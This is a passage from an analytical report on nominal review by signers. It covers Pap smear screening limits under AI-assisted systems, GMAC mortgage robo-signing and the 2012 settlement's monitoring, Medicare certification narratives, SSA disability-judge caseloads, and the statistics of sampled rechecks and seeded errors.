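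Under Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the instructions that laboratories must follow, each AI case counts as 0.5 and a full reading of the glass slide adds 1. The legal maximum is therefore 200 cases in eight hours if nobody looks at the glass, the same number FDA allowed for the ThinPrep machine in 2003.

The incentive is weaker with Genius than with the older machine, where any abnormality in the fields required a full reading and used up another whole slide of the allowance. With Genius, a screener who sees an obvious abnormality can report it after the digital review. She can explore the rest of the digital image without using more of her allowance, and uses more only if she decides she is uncertain enough to examine the glass slide. Time spent exploring isn't counted either, so a careful search of the whole image and a quick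 look at the gallery both count as half a slide.

Hologic tested the system on 1,994 slides at four laboratories, each with three teams of one screener and one pathologist. Every team read the slides first by hand, then with the older ThinPrep machine and finally with Genius, with at least 14 days between readings. An expert panel determined the correct diagnosis. Of the slides with high-grade lesions or cancer, the teams rated 26.0 per cent as less serious than they were when reading by hand, and 18.5 per cent with Genius. But with Genius they also wrongly rated 5.2 per cent of the less serious slides as high-grade or cancer, compared with 2.8 per cent by hand. Results varied between laboratories, and at one the teams caught fewer abnormal slides with Genius (87.7 per cent) than by hand (93.2 per cent).

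Hologic also compared the 12 screeners' speed with their accuracy. Their median time per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and the faster screeners were no less accurate than the slower ones. Hologic concluded that review time had not affected performance. But a skilled screener may be both fast and accurate, so comparing different people doesn't show what would happen if an employer made a slow screener work faster, which is what the Indiana study tested. The trial also used an unusually high share of abnormal slides, between 31 and 39 per cent at each laboratory compared with about 10 per cent in Indiana, and people tend to check less carefully when problems are rare.

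The limit of 200 still looks less extreme for Genius than it did for the older machine, because it allows an average of 144 seconds a case and 11 of the 12 median times were shorter than that. But the screeners were not working full time on the study, so it provides little evidence about the end of an eight-hour day. Hologic's marketing page *Genius Digital Diagnostics System* presents the half-slide count as a way to increase a laboratory's "workload potential". FDA had warned in 2010 that laboratories should never use the maximum as a performance target.

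Digital images also let people read slides outside the laboratory. CMS allowed this during the COVID-19 pandemic, even at places without their own laboratory certificate. ASCP's *CMS Memo Revokes Remote Review of Cytology Digital Images* (2025) reports that the agency withdrew permission in September 2025 because it had no legal power to make the exception permanent. The 1988 law requires screening to take place on the premises of a certified laboratory. Directors of pathology departments objected that the change, which took effect in March 2026, restricts established ways of working, according to CAP Today's *In support of remote cytology workflows* (2026). The rule does make a daily limit easier to enforce, since inspectors can count slides read in laboratories that keep records more easily than slides read at home.

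### New York's proposal to raise its limit

States may set stricter limits than the federal one. California's was 80 slides a day in 2010, and New York's is still 80 gynaecological slides. In August 2026 the New York State Department of Health proposed raising its limit to 100, the federal figure, in *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026). It took comments until 4 September.

Under the existing standard, a laboratory director can raise an accurate and experienced screener's limit to 96 and must notify the state. The proposal would delete this exception, which a maximum of 100 would make unnecessary. Directors would still have to reassess each screener's personal limit at least every six months, or every three months during the screener's first year with a machine.

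New York's limits also apply to machine-guided slides. Like FDA, the state counts a look at the machine-selected cells followed by a full reading as 1.5 slides. If a fifth of a screener's slides need a full reading, the change would raise her maximum from 114 slides a day to 142. Screeners with special permission can already examine 137, so the change would matter most to those without it. In Indiana, accuracy had already declined when screeners examined 118 slides a day.

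## Proof of review in mortgage affidavits and Medicare home-care certificates, 2010 to 2015

Limits on slides or patients control how much work a signer takes on, but regulators have also tried to make signers prove that they reviewed each item, usually by requiring a written record. They tried this with mortgage companies, whose employees had sworn to thousands of documents a month without reading them, and with physicians who certified that Medicare patients needed care at home.

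### What one signer swore he did

In many US states a lender must go to court to foreclose, or take and sell the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender usually supports its case with an affidavit, a written statement that someone swears is true. A judge who sees no real dispute can then rule without a trial.

Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, a servicer (a company that collects loan payments and deals with borrowers who fall behind). On 7 June 2010 Thomas Cox, the lawyer for Maine homeowner Nicole Bradbury, questioned him under oath for an hour and a half. The transcript is *Oral Deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010).

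Outside lawyers drafted each affidavit, including the sums owed. Stephan's 14 employees printed it, stamped his name and title on it and brought it to him in a folder. He compared the main figures with GMAC's computer records, looked at the borrower's name and the due date, and signed. He did not read every paragraph, and he agreed that he did not know whether anything apart from the balances and the due date was true. Bradbury's affidavit stated that a true copy of her loan note was attached, but Stephan never checked for attachments. His staff then took the affidavit to a notary, who is supposed to witness the signer's oath, but Stephan did not appear before the notary.

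Stephan estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, with about 400 new requests a day. At 400 documents in an eight-hour day, he would have had an average of 72 seconds for each. He said, however, that a summary judgment affidavit, the kind he had signed in Bradbury's case, took him five to ten minutes.

Both statements could be true, because the 400 also included deeds, mortgage transfers and other papers. If he spent 30 seconds on each of those, he could have signed about 62 affidavits a day at five minutes each, or 29 at ten minutes. But he also supervised two teams, and he kept no log of what he signed, so nobody could check his estimate. The notaries in his department logged what they notarised, but not how long anybody spent reading it.

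Six months earlier, he had given a less reassuring account in a Florida case, recorded in *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009). He put the volume at about 10,000 documents a month, roughly one a minute over 21 working days. He agreed that he did not sign from personal knowledge and that he took the documents at face value because his team had checked them. The team did not verify the information either. It relied on the outside lawyers, who relied on GMAC to tell them which company should foreclose, so each person could reasonably believe that somebody else had done the checking.

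The affidavits already had many of the features that regulators require as proof of review, including case-specific facts, a sworn statement, a named officer and a notary's confirmation. Stephan's pay did not depend on volume, and he believed he was following company policy. He had learned the job from another team leader in three days, with no written materials.

### How the testimony became public

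GMAC's lawyers had asked Cox to agree that the transcript would be used only in Bradbury's case, but he refused. Mother Jones' *Did GMAC Try to Bury Its Foreclosure Smoking Gun* (2010) reports that he sent the transcript to an email list of consumer lawyers. It then reached the blog of a Florida lawyer who called Stephan the "New Robo Signer". Robo-signing became the usual name for the practice.

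That September, GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states. Stephan had testified that he checked the figures on every summary judgment affidavit, and the 10,000 documents he handled each month were of many kinds. ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* went beyond this testimony by describing him as reviewing 10,000 foreclosure cases a month without ever reading the paperwork. National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010) quoted GMAC's defence that foreclosure begins only after many months of missed payments and after other efforts have failed.

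Neither Stephan nor a judge who relied on his affidavit could tell the sound cases from the others. GMAC still had a point, because an unread affidavit can be accurate, and many of these borrowers had probably missed their payments.

Cox could expose the practice because the affidavit made specific claims. It stated that Stephan had the loan records under his "custody and control" and that a copy of the note was attached, and Cox asked about both. A bare signature would have given him much less to question. So even a carelessly written record can be useful if someone later questions the signer. Computer records have similarly exposed lawyers who filed debt-collection complaints after only seconds of review, as a later section describes.

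### The terms of the 2012 settlement

State and federal investigations began in late 2010. Sworn statements by employees of several large servicers helped prompt them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Legal Enforcement of the National Mortgage Settlement* (2014). The investigations led to the National Mortgage Settlement of 2012, a $25 billion agreement between 49 states, federal officials and five companies, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Settlement Points to National Servicing Standards*. The companies were Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and GMAC's parent, Ally Financial.

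Ocwen, which had bought most of GMAC's loans, accepted the same servicing standards for its whole business in 2014. *Settlement Term Sheet* (2014), the copy attached to its agreement, requires signers to have personal knowledge of what they swear, which they may get by reviewing the company's records. They must confirm that they have seen reliable evidence of the default and of the right to foreclose. If one person does not know all the facts, the company must use separate affidavits.

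The table compares some of these terms with what Stephan described.

| Stephan's testimony | Term in the settlement | Likely effect on his work |
|---|---|---|
| Checked figures, did not read the rest | Signer must review the evidence behind every assertion | Large, if he obeyed it |
| Did not check attachments | Affidavit must be complete when signed, with records attached where the law requires | Large, and easy for others to check |
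| About 400 documents a day | Company must have enough staff and give them "reasonable time" | Depends on who decides what is reasonable |
| Pay did not depend on volume | No volume-based incentives that encourage "undue haste" | None |
| Three days' training, no manual | Training, with a certificate signed by the employee | More paperwork, perhaps better knowledge |

The ban on incentives would not have affected Stephan. It covers outside firms, which an employer might otherwise pay by the document, but like the Anti-Kickback Statute, it still allows a quota for an employee on a fixed salary. The term on reasonable time addresses that gap but sets no number of minutes and no maximum number of affidavits. The standards also do not require a log of review time, so a company could keep excellent records of training and notarisation without knowing how long anyone spent reading.

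The settlement also required signers to date their signatures and banned signature stamps. Like California's ban on rubber stamps for engineers, these rules give some protection against forgery but do not make anyone read the document.

### What the monitor checked and found

The parties appointed Joseph A. Smith Jr. as monitor. According to the Office of Mortgage Settlement Oversight's *Compliance in Progress* (2014), he measured compliance with 304 standards through 29 tests and later added four more. Each servicer set up an internal review group of employees or contractors who did not work in its mortgage operations. The group drew a sample of loans and marked each one pass or fail. An outside accounting or consulting firm then rechecked part of that sample for the monitor.

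Smith (2016), in *Original Servicers' Final Compliance Update*, gives the usual basis for the sample: a confidence level of 95 per cent, an expected error rate of 5 per cent and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. With *p* as the expected error rate and *e* as the margin, the standard formula for the number of files is

1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *e*²

which comes to about 456. A company with 5,000 affidavits and one with 500,000 would need samples of nearly the same size. This is the main attraction of sampling, because the cost of checking hardly grows with the volume of signatures.

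Foreclosure affidavits were subject to two tests. The test of their preparation used a sample, and a company failed if more than 5 per cent of the sampled items contained errors. The test of their "integrity" examined the company's policies and procedures once a year and had no error rate. Smith (2015), in *Monitor's Report Updating the Status of the Potential Violations*, describes this second kind of test as an overall yes-or-no judgement. A good written policy gives a company an advantage in such a test, regardless of how its signers work in practice.

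According to *Oversight Update* (Smith, 2013), the companies failed ten tests between the third quarter of 2012 and the middle of 2013. Most involved letters to borrowers and requests to change loan terms, and none concerned the preparation or integrity of foreclosure affidavits.

One failure did concern sworn statements. A bankruptcy filing halts foreclosure, and the servicer must ask the court for permission to resume. Bank of America had supported such requests with affidavits that misstated the amounts borrowers owed. Its internal review group reported this failure only after the monitor's staff asked for more information and the group repeated the test.

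The bank blamed errors in its systems and process controls. A signer who compared an affidavit with the bank's computer, as Stephan did at GMAC, would have missed any error that was already in the computer. A signer whose "personal knowledge" comes from company records can confirm only that the affidavit matches those records.

The monitor found no failures at five servicers in the second half of 2013. A sixth, Green Tree, had bought some of GMAC's loans and failed eight tests in its first quarter of testing, including two on amounts stated in bankruptcy papers. National Mortgage Professional's *Nationwide Settlement Monitor* (2015) reports a single failure among five servicers in the second half of 2014, on a loan modification test. All five passed every test in the third quarter of 2015, the last that the monitor tested for most of the companies. The tests could still detect serious problems.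 Inside Mortgage Finance's *Ocwen Fails More Metrics Under Settlement* (2016) reports that Ocwen mistimed 24.2 per cent of its notices about insurance that it bought on borrowers' behalf, against a limit of 5 per cent.

This is reasonable evidence that the companies' paperwork became accurate, or at least met the agreed standard, but weaker evidence that signers began to read what they signed. The monitor's summaries give an error rate only when a company fails, so a company that got 4.9 per cent of its affidavits wrong would look the same as one that got none wrong. Testing began two years after the scandal broke, so there is no earlier rate for comparison. A company could also pass by improving its software and its lawyers' drafts, without its signers changing how they worked.

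A homeowner may not care which of these happened, as long as the affidavit is right. But it matters to anyone who wants the signer to be an independent check on the software, because finding that sampled affidavits are accurate does not show whether the signer would notice when the software fails.

The checking for the first two quarters of 2013 took 270 professionals about 97,000 hours, close to 47 people working full time for a year. That covered every test at five companies, not just the affidavits. The checking for the third quarter of 2015 took about 21,000 hours. Companies that failed a test had the chance to correct the problem, and faced court penalties of up to $1 million, or $5 million in some circumstances, only if they failed again soon afterwards.

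The internal review groups were the weakest point in the design because each company paid for its own. Bank of America's group reported to the chief risk officer, who did not run mortgage operations (Office of Mortgage Settlement Oversight, 2014). This internal separation was sensible, but the bankruptcy error suggests that questions from outside the company were still necessary.

### Physicians' narratives for home care

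Medicare pays for nursing and therapy at home only if a physician certifies that the patient needs them. For a few years from 2011, it also required the physician to write a narrative explaining why. This went further than the mortgage standards, which allowed standard-form affidavits, because the narrative was supposed to contain the physician's own reasoning.

A home-care agency bills Medicare, but the physician writes the narrative, so the agency can lose its payment if the physician, who has no stake in the bill, writes one vague sentence. This gives the agency a strong reason to offer the physician ready-made wording, much as GMAC's lawyers supplied Stephan with a finished affidavit. The physician has little reason to refuse, since signing the agency's wording is much quicker than writing a narrative.

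Payment audits can make this problem hard to see. Medicare counts a payment as improper if it breaks the programme's rules, even if the only fault is a missing document. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 certificates and find that 30 patients did not need home care, while another 200 did need it but their physicians wrote too little or nothing. The improper payment rate would be 23 per cent, although only 3 per cent of the payments were for unnecessary care.

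If the agencies then handed out a good template and the number of poor narratives fell from 200 to 20, the improper payment rate would drop to 5 per cent. The same 30 patients would still receive care they don't need, and the physicians might have thought no harder than before. An official who looked only at the overall rate would probably conclude that the rule had worked. The official could also easily have mistaken the original 23 per cent for evidence of widespread fraud, when most of it was bad paperwork.

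### Records that are harder to fake

An auditor can use a computer to check in a moment whether 400 certificates each contain a written reason. Checking whether the reasons are right means opening the files, which would take more than 33 hours at five minutes each. Templates work because they pass the quick check and only the slow one exposes them.

Software that looks for repeated text is a possible compromise, but staff can vary the wording, and honest narratives may be similar because the patients have similar needs. For example, two people recovering from the same hip operation may well need home care for the same reason.

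Case-specific facts help show that a signer reviewed the file, but the lawyers had already filled in the many such facts in Stephan's affidavits, so he only had to recognise them. A stronger record would leave a blank for the signer to complete from the original file. For a foreclosure, this might be the date of the last full payment, and for home care, what happened when the patient last tried to climb the stairs. An auditor can check such an answer against the file much faster than they can judge a paragraph of reasoning.

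A small sample is then enough to expose a lot of skipping. Suppose a signer reads 90 per cent of her files and guesses the answers for the rest, getting a quarter of those guesses right. Each of her answers has a 92.5 per cent chance of being right. If an auditor checks 20 at random, the chance that all are right is 0.925²⁰, or about 21 per cent, so the auditor would find at least one wrong answer nearly four times out of five. Careful signers also make mistakes, so one wrong answer is only a reason to check more of her files.

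The question should also vary from file to file. If the form always asks for the last payment date, an assistant can look it up in advance and the signer can copy it without reading anything else. A question about the strongest fact against her decision is harder to prepare for, and it bears directly on whether she could have decided differently. However, the answers take longer to audit, and some straightforward cases have no real counter-argument to record.

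It also matters who typed the entry and when. If the system records both, a manager can't easily have a dozen paragraphs written the night before an inspection. Accountants have fabricated audit papers after the event, as a later section describes, and a reliable time stamp makes that harder. A time stamp would not have revealed that Stephan's staff prepared documents for him, unless they had to log in under their own names.

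All of these features take the signer's time, even on files where the answer is obvious. A physician who spends three more minutes on each of 20 certificates loses an hour with patients. An employer could reduce the burden by requiring the fuller record for only a random tenth of files and revealing which ones after the signer has made her decision. She would have to read every file as if she might have to explain it, unless the system let her reopen the chosen ones and read them late.

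## Case limits and focused reviews for disability judges, 2011 to 2025

Judges who decide disability appeals for the Social Security Administration (SSA) also sign documents that other people draft. SSA pays monthly benefits to Americans who cannot work because of illness or injury. State officials decide each claim first and reconsider it if the claimant objects. A claimant they refuse twice can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an SSA employee whose independence the law protects. The judge reads the file, usually hears the claimant, decides the claim, and gives a decision writer the outcome and the reasons for it. The writer drafts the decision, and the judge edits and signs it.

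### A target of 500 to 700 cases

In 2007 SSA asked each full-time judge to issue 500 to 700 dispositions (decisions plus dismissals) a year to shorten a long queue of appeals. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Social Security Disability* (2021) that SSA kept no record of how it chose these numbers. In each of the three previous years, fewer than half of the judges had reached 500. A working year of 2,000 hours allows four hours each for 500 dispositions and just under three for 700.

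The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Workload Trends* (2012) covers fiscal year 2010, when 1,398 judges issued between one and 3,620 dispositions each. The judge with the most had an average of 33 minutes per case for the file, the hearing and the decision, although dispositions include dismissals, which may take much less work. On average, judges approved 67 per cent of the claims they decided. This share, called the allowance rate, ranged from 8.6 to 99.7 per cent among judges with at least 200 dispositions. One office in the Dallas region had a judge who approved 9 per cent and another who approved 95 per cent. Offices are supposed to assign cases in rotation, so differences between claimants are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

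Approving a claim took less work than refusing it. SSA estimated that drafting a sound decision took about four hours for a full approval and eight for a refusal or a partial approval. A refusal can be overturned on appeal, while a claimant who wins everything has no reason to appeal, and SSA sends nobody to the hearing to argue against the claim. Decision writers do most of the drafting, so a judge saves less than four hours of her own time by approving a claim, but she can also approve a strong claim from the file without a hearing.

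Seven judges told the inspector general's staff that colleagues under pressure to meet the target might have approved more claims for this reason. Of the 12 judges with the highest allowance rates, nine decided more cases than the average colleague in their office. But one judge in Shreveport, Louisiana, decided 1,274 cases that year, against an average of 504 for the others in the office, and approved only a quarter of them.

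### The Huntington case

David Daugherty was a judge at SSA's office in Huntington, West Virginia. The Department of Justice reports that from 2004 he sought out pending cases handled by Eric Conn, a Kentucky lawyer who represented claimants, and reassigned them to himself. According to ABA Journal's *Former administrative law judge pleads guilty to taking bribes in $550M disability*, he took more than $609,000 from Conn. Prosecutors accused him of approving more than 3,100 claims in return, which committed the government to over $550 million in lifetime benefits. The bribes work out to just under $200 per approved claim.

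Daugherty pleaded guilty in 2017 to two counts of receiving illegal gratuities. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to repay over $93 million. Conn had fled by the time he was sentenced to 12 years, according to the Department of Justice. The department also says that after SSA demoted the chief judge of the Huntington office, the judge plotted with Conn to discredit an employee who was talking to investigators.

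Taking the money was already a crime, but the scheme was practical because SSA's software let a judge choose his own cases. In June 2011 SSA's acting chief judge restricted who could assign cases, and the agency then changed the software to stop judges from assigning cases to themselves.

### The limit, the warning signs and the reviews

SSA also limited the new cases a judge could receive to 1,200 in fiscal 2012, which began in October 2011, and managers lowered the limit every year until it reached 760 in 2015. The first limit affected very few judges. Eight had issued more than 1,200 dispositions in 2010, and four did in 2011, before it applied. A limit of 760 allows about two hours and 40 minutes a case. The limit covered assignments rather than decisions, so a judge with a backlog could lawfully sign more than 760 decisions in a year.

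From fiscal 2011 SSA also built an early monitoring system that tracked warning signs for each judge, including the number of dispositions, the allowance rate, the number of claims decided without a hearing, and how often the same lawyer appeared. Any one of these can have an innocent explanation. For example, three of the 12 judges with the highest allowance rates in 2010 had decided between 72 and 97 per cent of their cases without a hearing. Some of their colleagues disliked deciding claims on the file alone, so some offices sent claims that seemed suitable for this to judges who were willing. Decisions made without a hearing are generally approvals, so a judge who receives many such claims will have a high allowance rate however carefully she reads. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges from Our February 2012 Report Who Had the Highest* (2017),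 SSA does not investigate a judge because of the allowance rate alone.

When several signs appear together, SSA may order a focused review, in which its appeals staff reread a sample of one judge's decisions. The law limits what such a review can do. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Review of Administrative Law Judges' Decisions* (2012) traces the limit to a programme that began in 1981, in which SSA rechecked the decisions of judges with high allowance rates before paying the claimants. The judges' association sued, and in 1984 a federal court held that the programme had created an "atmosphere of tension and unfairness" contrary to the spirit of the law on judges' independence, though it did not find the programme illegal.

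Since 1998, SSA's regulations have barred it from selecting decisions for review before payment based on who made them. It can review a particular judge's decisions only once they are 60 days old, when it ordinarily can no longer change them. A focused review can therefore lead to training, an order to follow policy or discipline, but claimants whose cases the judge decided badly usually keep the same result.

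SSA can still correct decisions it selects at random. In fiscal 2011 its staff checked 3,692 approvals before payment. The Appeals Council, the agency's own review body, took up 813 of them, or 22 per cent, and sent 550 back to the judges for more work. By January 2012 it had decided another 135 itself and reversed only five. The first year's sample contained no refusals because the staff were new. Checking only approvals could make refusal the safer decision for a judge, although claimants can appeal against refusals.

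### Results by 2016

The average allowance rate fell from 67 per cent in fiscal 2010 to 55 per cent in 2016. The inspector general's 2017 report also followed up on the 24 judges with the highest and lowest rates in 2010. One had two focused reviews and training, and their rate dropped from 96 to 76 per cent. A second received a mentor and training, and another review then found that their decisions complied with policy. A third kept making the same kinds of error after two rounds of training. SSA put that judge on paid leave in May 2014 and asked to remove them, but the hearing on the request did not take place until March 2017.

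The second judge's result is better evidence of substantive review than the first's. A judge who learns that a 96 per cent approval rate attracts attention can lower it by refusing more people, without reading any more of their files. Checking whether the decisions improved requires rereading them.

SSA had done focused reviews of ten of the 24 judges. Six of those ten were still deciding cases in 2016, and four of the six no longer had extreme rates. Of the 14 judges without a focused review, seven were still deciding cases, and three of the seven no longer had extreme rates. The comparison slightly favours the reviews, but the numbers are tiny and SSA did not choose the reviewed judges at random. Some judges would also probably have become less extreme without a review, because people picked for an extreme year tend to be less extreme later.

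The effect of the case limit is even harder to identify. The average allowance rate had been falling since 2008, and it dropped from 67.2 to 62.5 per cent in fiscal 2011, the year before the first limit. More than a third of the decline between 2010 and 2016 therefore came before any limit applied. Several other things changed in the same years:

- The Huntington case alarmed many judges, who began to look more closely at their files, according to an SSA manager quoted in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Factors Related to Decreased Administrative Law Judge Productivity* (2017).
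- SSA began to score each judge on how appeals turned out and to show judges how they compared with their colleagues.
- A 2015 regulation required claimants to submit all their medical evidence, including evidence against their claim.
- SSA hired hundreds of judges, and nine of the 12 with the lowest allowance rates in 2016 had joined after 2010.

The inspector general's June 2017 report attributed the fall in the share of judges issuing at least 500 dispositions, from 59 per cent in 2010 to 26 per cent in 2016, to the falling case limit. That seems doubtful, because a judge with 760 new cases has more than enough to reach 500. GAO found that 81 per cent of fully available judges met the target in fiscal 2019, when a judge still needed permission to exceed 700. SSA had hired almost 700 decision writers in 2018 and 2019. A shortage of staff to prepare cases and draft decisions is a more convincing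 explanation for the low output of 2016.

Lower output, whatever its cause, meant longer waits for claimants. Between fiscal 2011 and 2016, pending cases rose from about 705,000 to over 1.1 million and the average wait from 426 to 543 days. GAO reported that 1.2 per cent of applicants who appealed between 2008 and 2019 died before receiving a final decision.

SSA also kept pushing judges to decide more cases while it limited the number they received. By 2017 judges had to schedule an average of 50 hearings a month or risk losing permission to work from home. A House committee's staff concluded in 2014 that pressure to meet the target had led some judges to make improper decisions. The committee asked for an independent study of how long the work takes, but SSA declined, so neither the target nor the limit was based on an established time per case. Of the 54 judges who answered GAO's survey,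 47 called the target too high. The average case file had grown fivefold since SSA set the target.

### Fiscal 2023, with no limit

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (September 2025) examined fiscal 2023. By then SSA had neither a minimum number of dispositions nor a limit on assignments. Judges also had much less work, because the total number of decisions had fallen by nearly half between 2018 and 2022, according to *Inspector General's Report on Administrative Law Judges* (2023), a notice from NOSSCR, an association of claimants' representatives. The busiest judge in 2023 issued 609 dispositions, so the old limit of 760 would have affected nobody.

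| | Fiscal 2010 | Fiscal 2016 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on new cases per judge | None | 760 | None |
| Average dispositions per judge | 489 | 385 | 301 |
| Average allowance rate | 67% | 55% | 57% |
| Judges with the 12 highest rates who decided more cases than their office colleagues | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

The number of judges who approved more than 70 per cent of claims fell by two-thirds between 2010 and 2023. Eleven of the 12 judges with the lowest allowance rates still decided fewer cases than their office average, as one would expect if refusals take longer. But most of the judges with the highest rates were no longer faster than their colleagues, and the inspector general's staff did not know why. The monitoring system was designed to catch judges who approved many claims quickly, so it may have discouraged them from doing so. Judges with 300 cases a year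 also have less need to save time than judges with 500. Because caseloads had fallen without a limit, the 2023 figures cannot show what would happen if SSA dropped the limit in a busy year.

Judges' allowance rates still varied widely, from 6 to 95 per cent. In one office, one judge approved 91 per cent of claims and another approved 21 per cent.

### Allowance rates as a sign of nominal review

For the 2025 report, the inspector general's staff looked at how the Appeals Council had assessed decisions by the 12 judges with the highest allowance rates and the 12 with the lowest. For most of these judges, the council found more than 70 per cent of the decisions it reviewed (the "agree rate") sufficiently supported by evidence and free of serious legal error. The inspector general concluded that a high or low allowance rate does not in itself indicate wrong decisions.

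That conclusion is reasonable, but the agree rate is weak support for it, especially for judges who approve nearly everyone. SSA calculates the rate from appealed cases, and claimants appeal refusals. The judge with the highest allowance rate in 2023 made 244 decisions and refused about 13 claims, so appeals could reveal little about the other 231. The judge with the lowest rate refused 150 of 160, so the council had far more to check. The council reviewed only two decisions by one of the 24 judges. If half of a judge's decisions were faulty, there would be a one in four chance that two picked at random were both sound. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judge Allowance Rates, Quality, and Length of Service* gives SSA's national goal as 85 per cent, so even 70 per cent is not a high standard.

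SSA had also done focused reviews of 12 of the 24 judges, rereading 35 to 61 decisions for each. These reviews found unsupported conclusions, incomplete records and failures to fully weigh evidence. The inspector general's staff did not verify these findings, and their report does not give the share of decisions with these faults.

An earlier audit suggests that a high allowance rate is more informative when the judge also works fast. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014) looked for judges who had issued at least 700 dispositions and approved at least 85 per cent of claims in any two years from 2007 to 2013. Greszler's *SSA Investigation of Judges Shows $2 Billion in Questionable DI Payments* (2014) reports that the auditors found 44 such judges and sampled 275 of their decisions. Nearly 80 per cent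 of the sample did not comply with SSA's policies, according to the version of her article in The Daily Signal. A decision can break a policy and still reach the right answer, and the 2014 auditors may have applied a stricter test than the Appeals Council does. Still, the result is far worse than anything the 2025 report found among judges chosen for their allowance rates alone.

Allowance rates are most useful for comparing judges who receive similar cases, which rotation within an office is meant to ensure. Even then, a difference in rates shows only that two judges disagree. The Appeals Council can uphold both because the same evidence may reasonably support either decision. If SSA treated every unusual rate as a fault, it would in effect set a quota of refusals, which would conflict with judges' duty to decide each case without pressure to approve a particular percentage.

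The allowance rate also fails to identify judges who sign without reading but approve a typical share of claims. A judge who drew lots and approved 57 per cent of claims would match the national average. If that judge's caseload were also ordinary, SSA would find the problem only by rereading the files.

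## Rechecking a sample of signed work, 2013 to 2026

Rereading every file would take about as much work as the original review, so auditors reread a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. If faults are rare, the sample has to be surprisingly large.

### How many files an auditor has to reread

Let *p* be the share of signed files that are faulty and *n* the number of files the auditor draws at random. The chance that she finds at least one faulty file is

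1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2 per cent of the files are faulty, an auditor who rereads 50 chosen at random has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of picking at least one faulty file. She would need to reread 149 for a 95 per cent chance, or about 600 if only one file in 200 were faulty.

An auditor who finds only one faulty file in a sample learns little about the signer. Suppose 2 per cent of one signer's files are faulty and 4 per cent of another's. A sample of 50 would contain exactly one faulty file 37 per cent of the time for the first signer and 27 per cent for the second.

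The Pap smear recheck has the same difficulty. Suppose 5 per cent of slides are abnormal and a supervisor rechecks 500 that one screener called negative. The 500 will contain about five misses if the screener misses a fifth of abnormal slides, and about one if she misses a twentieth. A supervisor who acts on three or more misses would wrongly suspect the more accurate screener about one time in seven and clear the less accurate one about one time in nine.

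With 1,000 rechecked slides and a threshold of six misses, both risks fall to about 5 per cent. But under the 10 per cent rule, a screener who reads 100 slides a day has fewer than ten of them rechecked, so 500 rechecks take about ten weeks and 1,000 take about five months. In those five months the careless screener would miss about 100 abnormal slides, and the recheck would find ten of them.

### When the rechecker misses faults too

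These figures are accurate only if the second reader catches every error. Gill, the cytology consultant who wanted a lower slide limit, argued in 2012 that rechecks usually find too few errors because they rely on the same fallible process as the first reading. A recheck that misses more errors makes the original screening look better.

He gave three combinations of good and bad screening that all produce an apparent miss rate of about 5 per cent. The table shows them for a laboratory that has 100 abnormal slides and rechecks every negative slide. The apparent rate is the number of misses found divided by the total number of abnormal slides found.

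| Abnormal slides the screener catches | Share of the rest that the rechecker catches | Misses found, on average | Apparent miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50% | 5 | 5.3% | 10% |
| 80 | 25% | 5 | 5.9% | 20% |
| 70 | 12.5% | 3.75 | 5.1% | 30% |

Gill also cited a laboratory that rechecked 200,000 Pap tests in three months and reported no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners. That is about 3,000 rechecked tests per screener. If 5 per cent of slides were abnormal, even a screener who missed only one in twenty of them should have had about eight errors. Poor rechecking is a much more likely explanation than 33 nearly perfect screeners. Laboratories have little incentive to recheck well, since every error they find makes their own work look worse.

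New York has tried to protect the quality of the recheck by counting rechecked slides toward the rechecker's own daily limit (New York State Department of Health, *Comments and Responses to Proposed Cytopathology Standards*, 2016). This raises staffing costs. If ten screeners each read 80 slides a day, New York's limit, rechecking a tenth of their negatives takes up nearly all of an eleventh person's allowance. The department had also proposed to let doctors who order Pap smears see the recheck records, which would have provided a useful outside check on laboratories that never find errors, but it dropped the idea after a commenter objected.

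### Measuring the miss rate with seeded errors

A seeded error avoids the problem of the fallible rechecker, because the auditor already knows the right answer. It also saves work. If a supervisor slips 25 abnormal slides into a screener's normal workload, the careless screener will miss about five and the careful one about one, the same counts that 500 rechecks produce. At 4.8 minutes a slide, 500 rechecks take 40 hours, while the screener reads the 25 seeded slides in two.

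A laboratory that seeded two abnormal slides in every 100 would have these counts in under three weeks instead of ten. Rechecks are slow because most of the slides are normal and have nothing for the screener to miss.

Preparing the seeds takes effort, however. The laboratory needs confirmed abnormal slides that look like ordinary cases, since a screener who recognises a test will take extra care. It also has to attach an invented patient to each slide and withdraw the case before anyone acts on the result. In other settings, a seeded error such as a fake request for surgery or a false entry in a court file could do serious harm if someone acted on it, so there has to be a reliable way to remove it.

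Seeding errors can also change the behaviour it measures, because it makes errors more common. If one file in 1,000 is naturally faulty and an employer seeds errors in one in 100, faults become about 11 times as common, so reviewers may pay more attention. The extra attention would be a good reason to seed errors, but the measured miss rate would then be lower than the rate without seeds.

The auditor also has to check how the signer treats sound files, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every seeded error. Seeded errors also test only for the kinds of fault the auditor thought of. A reviewer may reliably spot a missing signature and still overlook a medical record that contradicts the diagnosis.

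### The Gujarat experiment

A second team can measure the pollution in a factory's waste water again soon after the auditor leaves, which is easier than planting a known amount for the auditor to find. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a randomised experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

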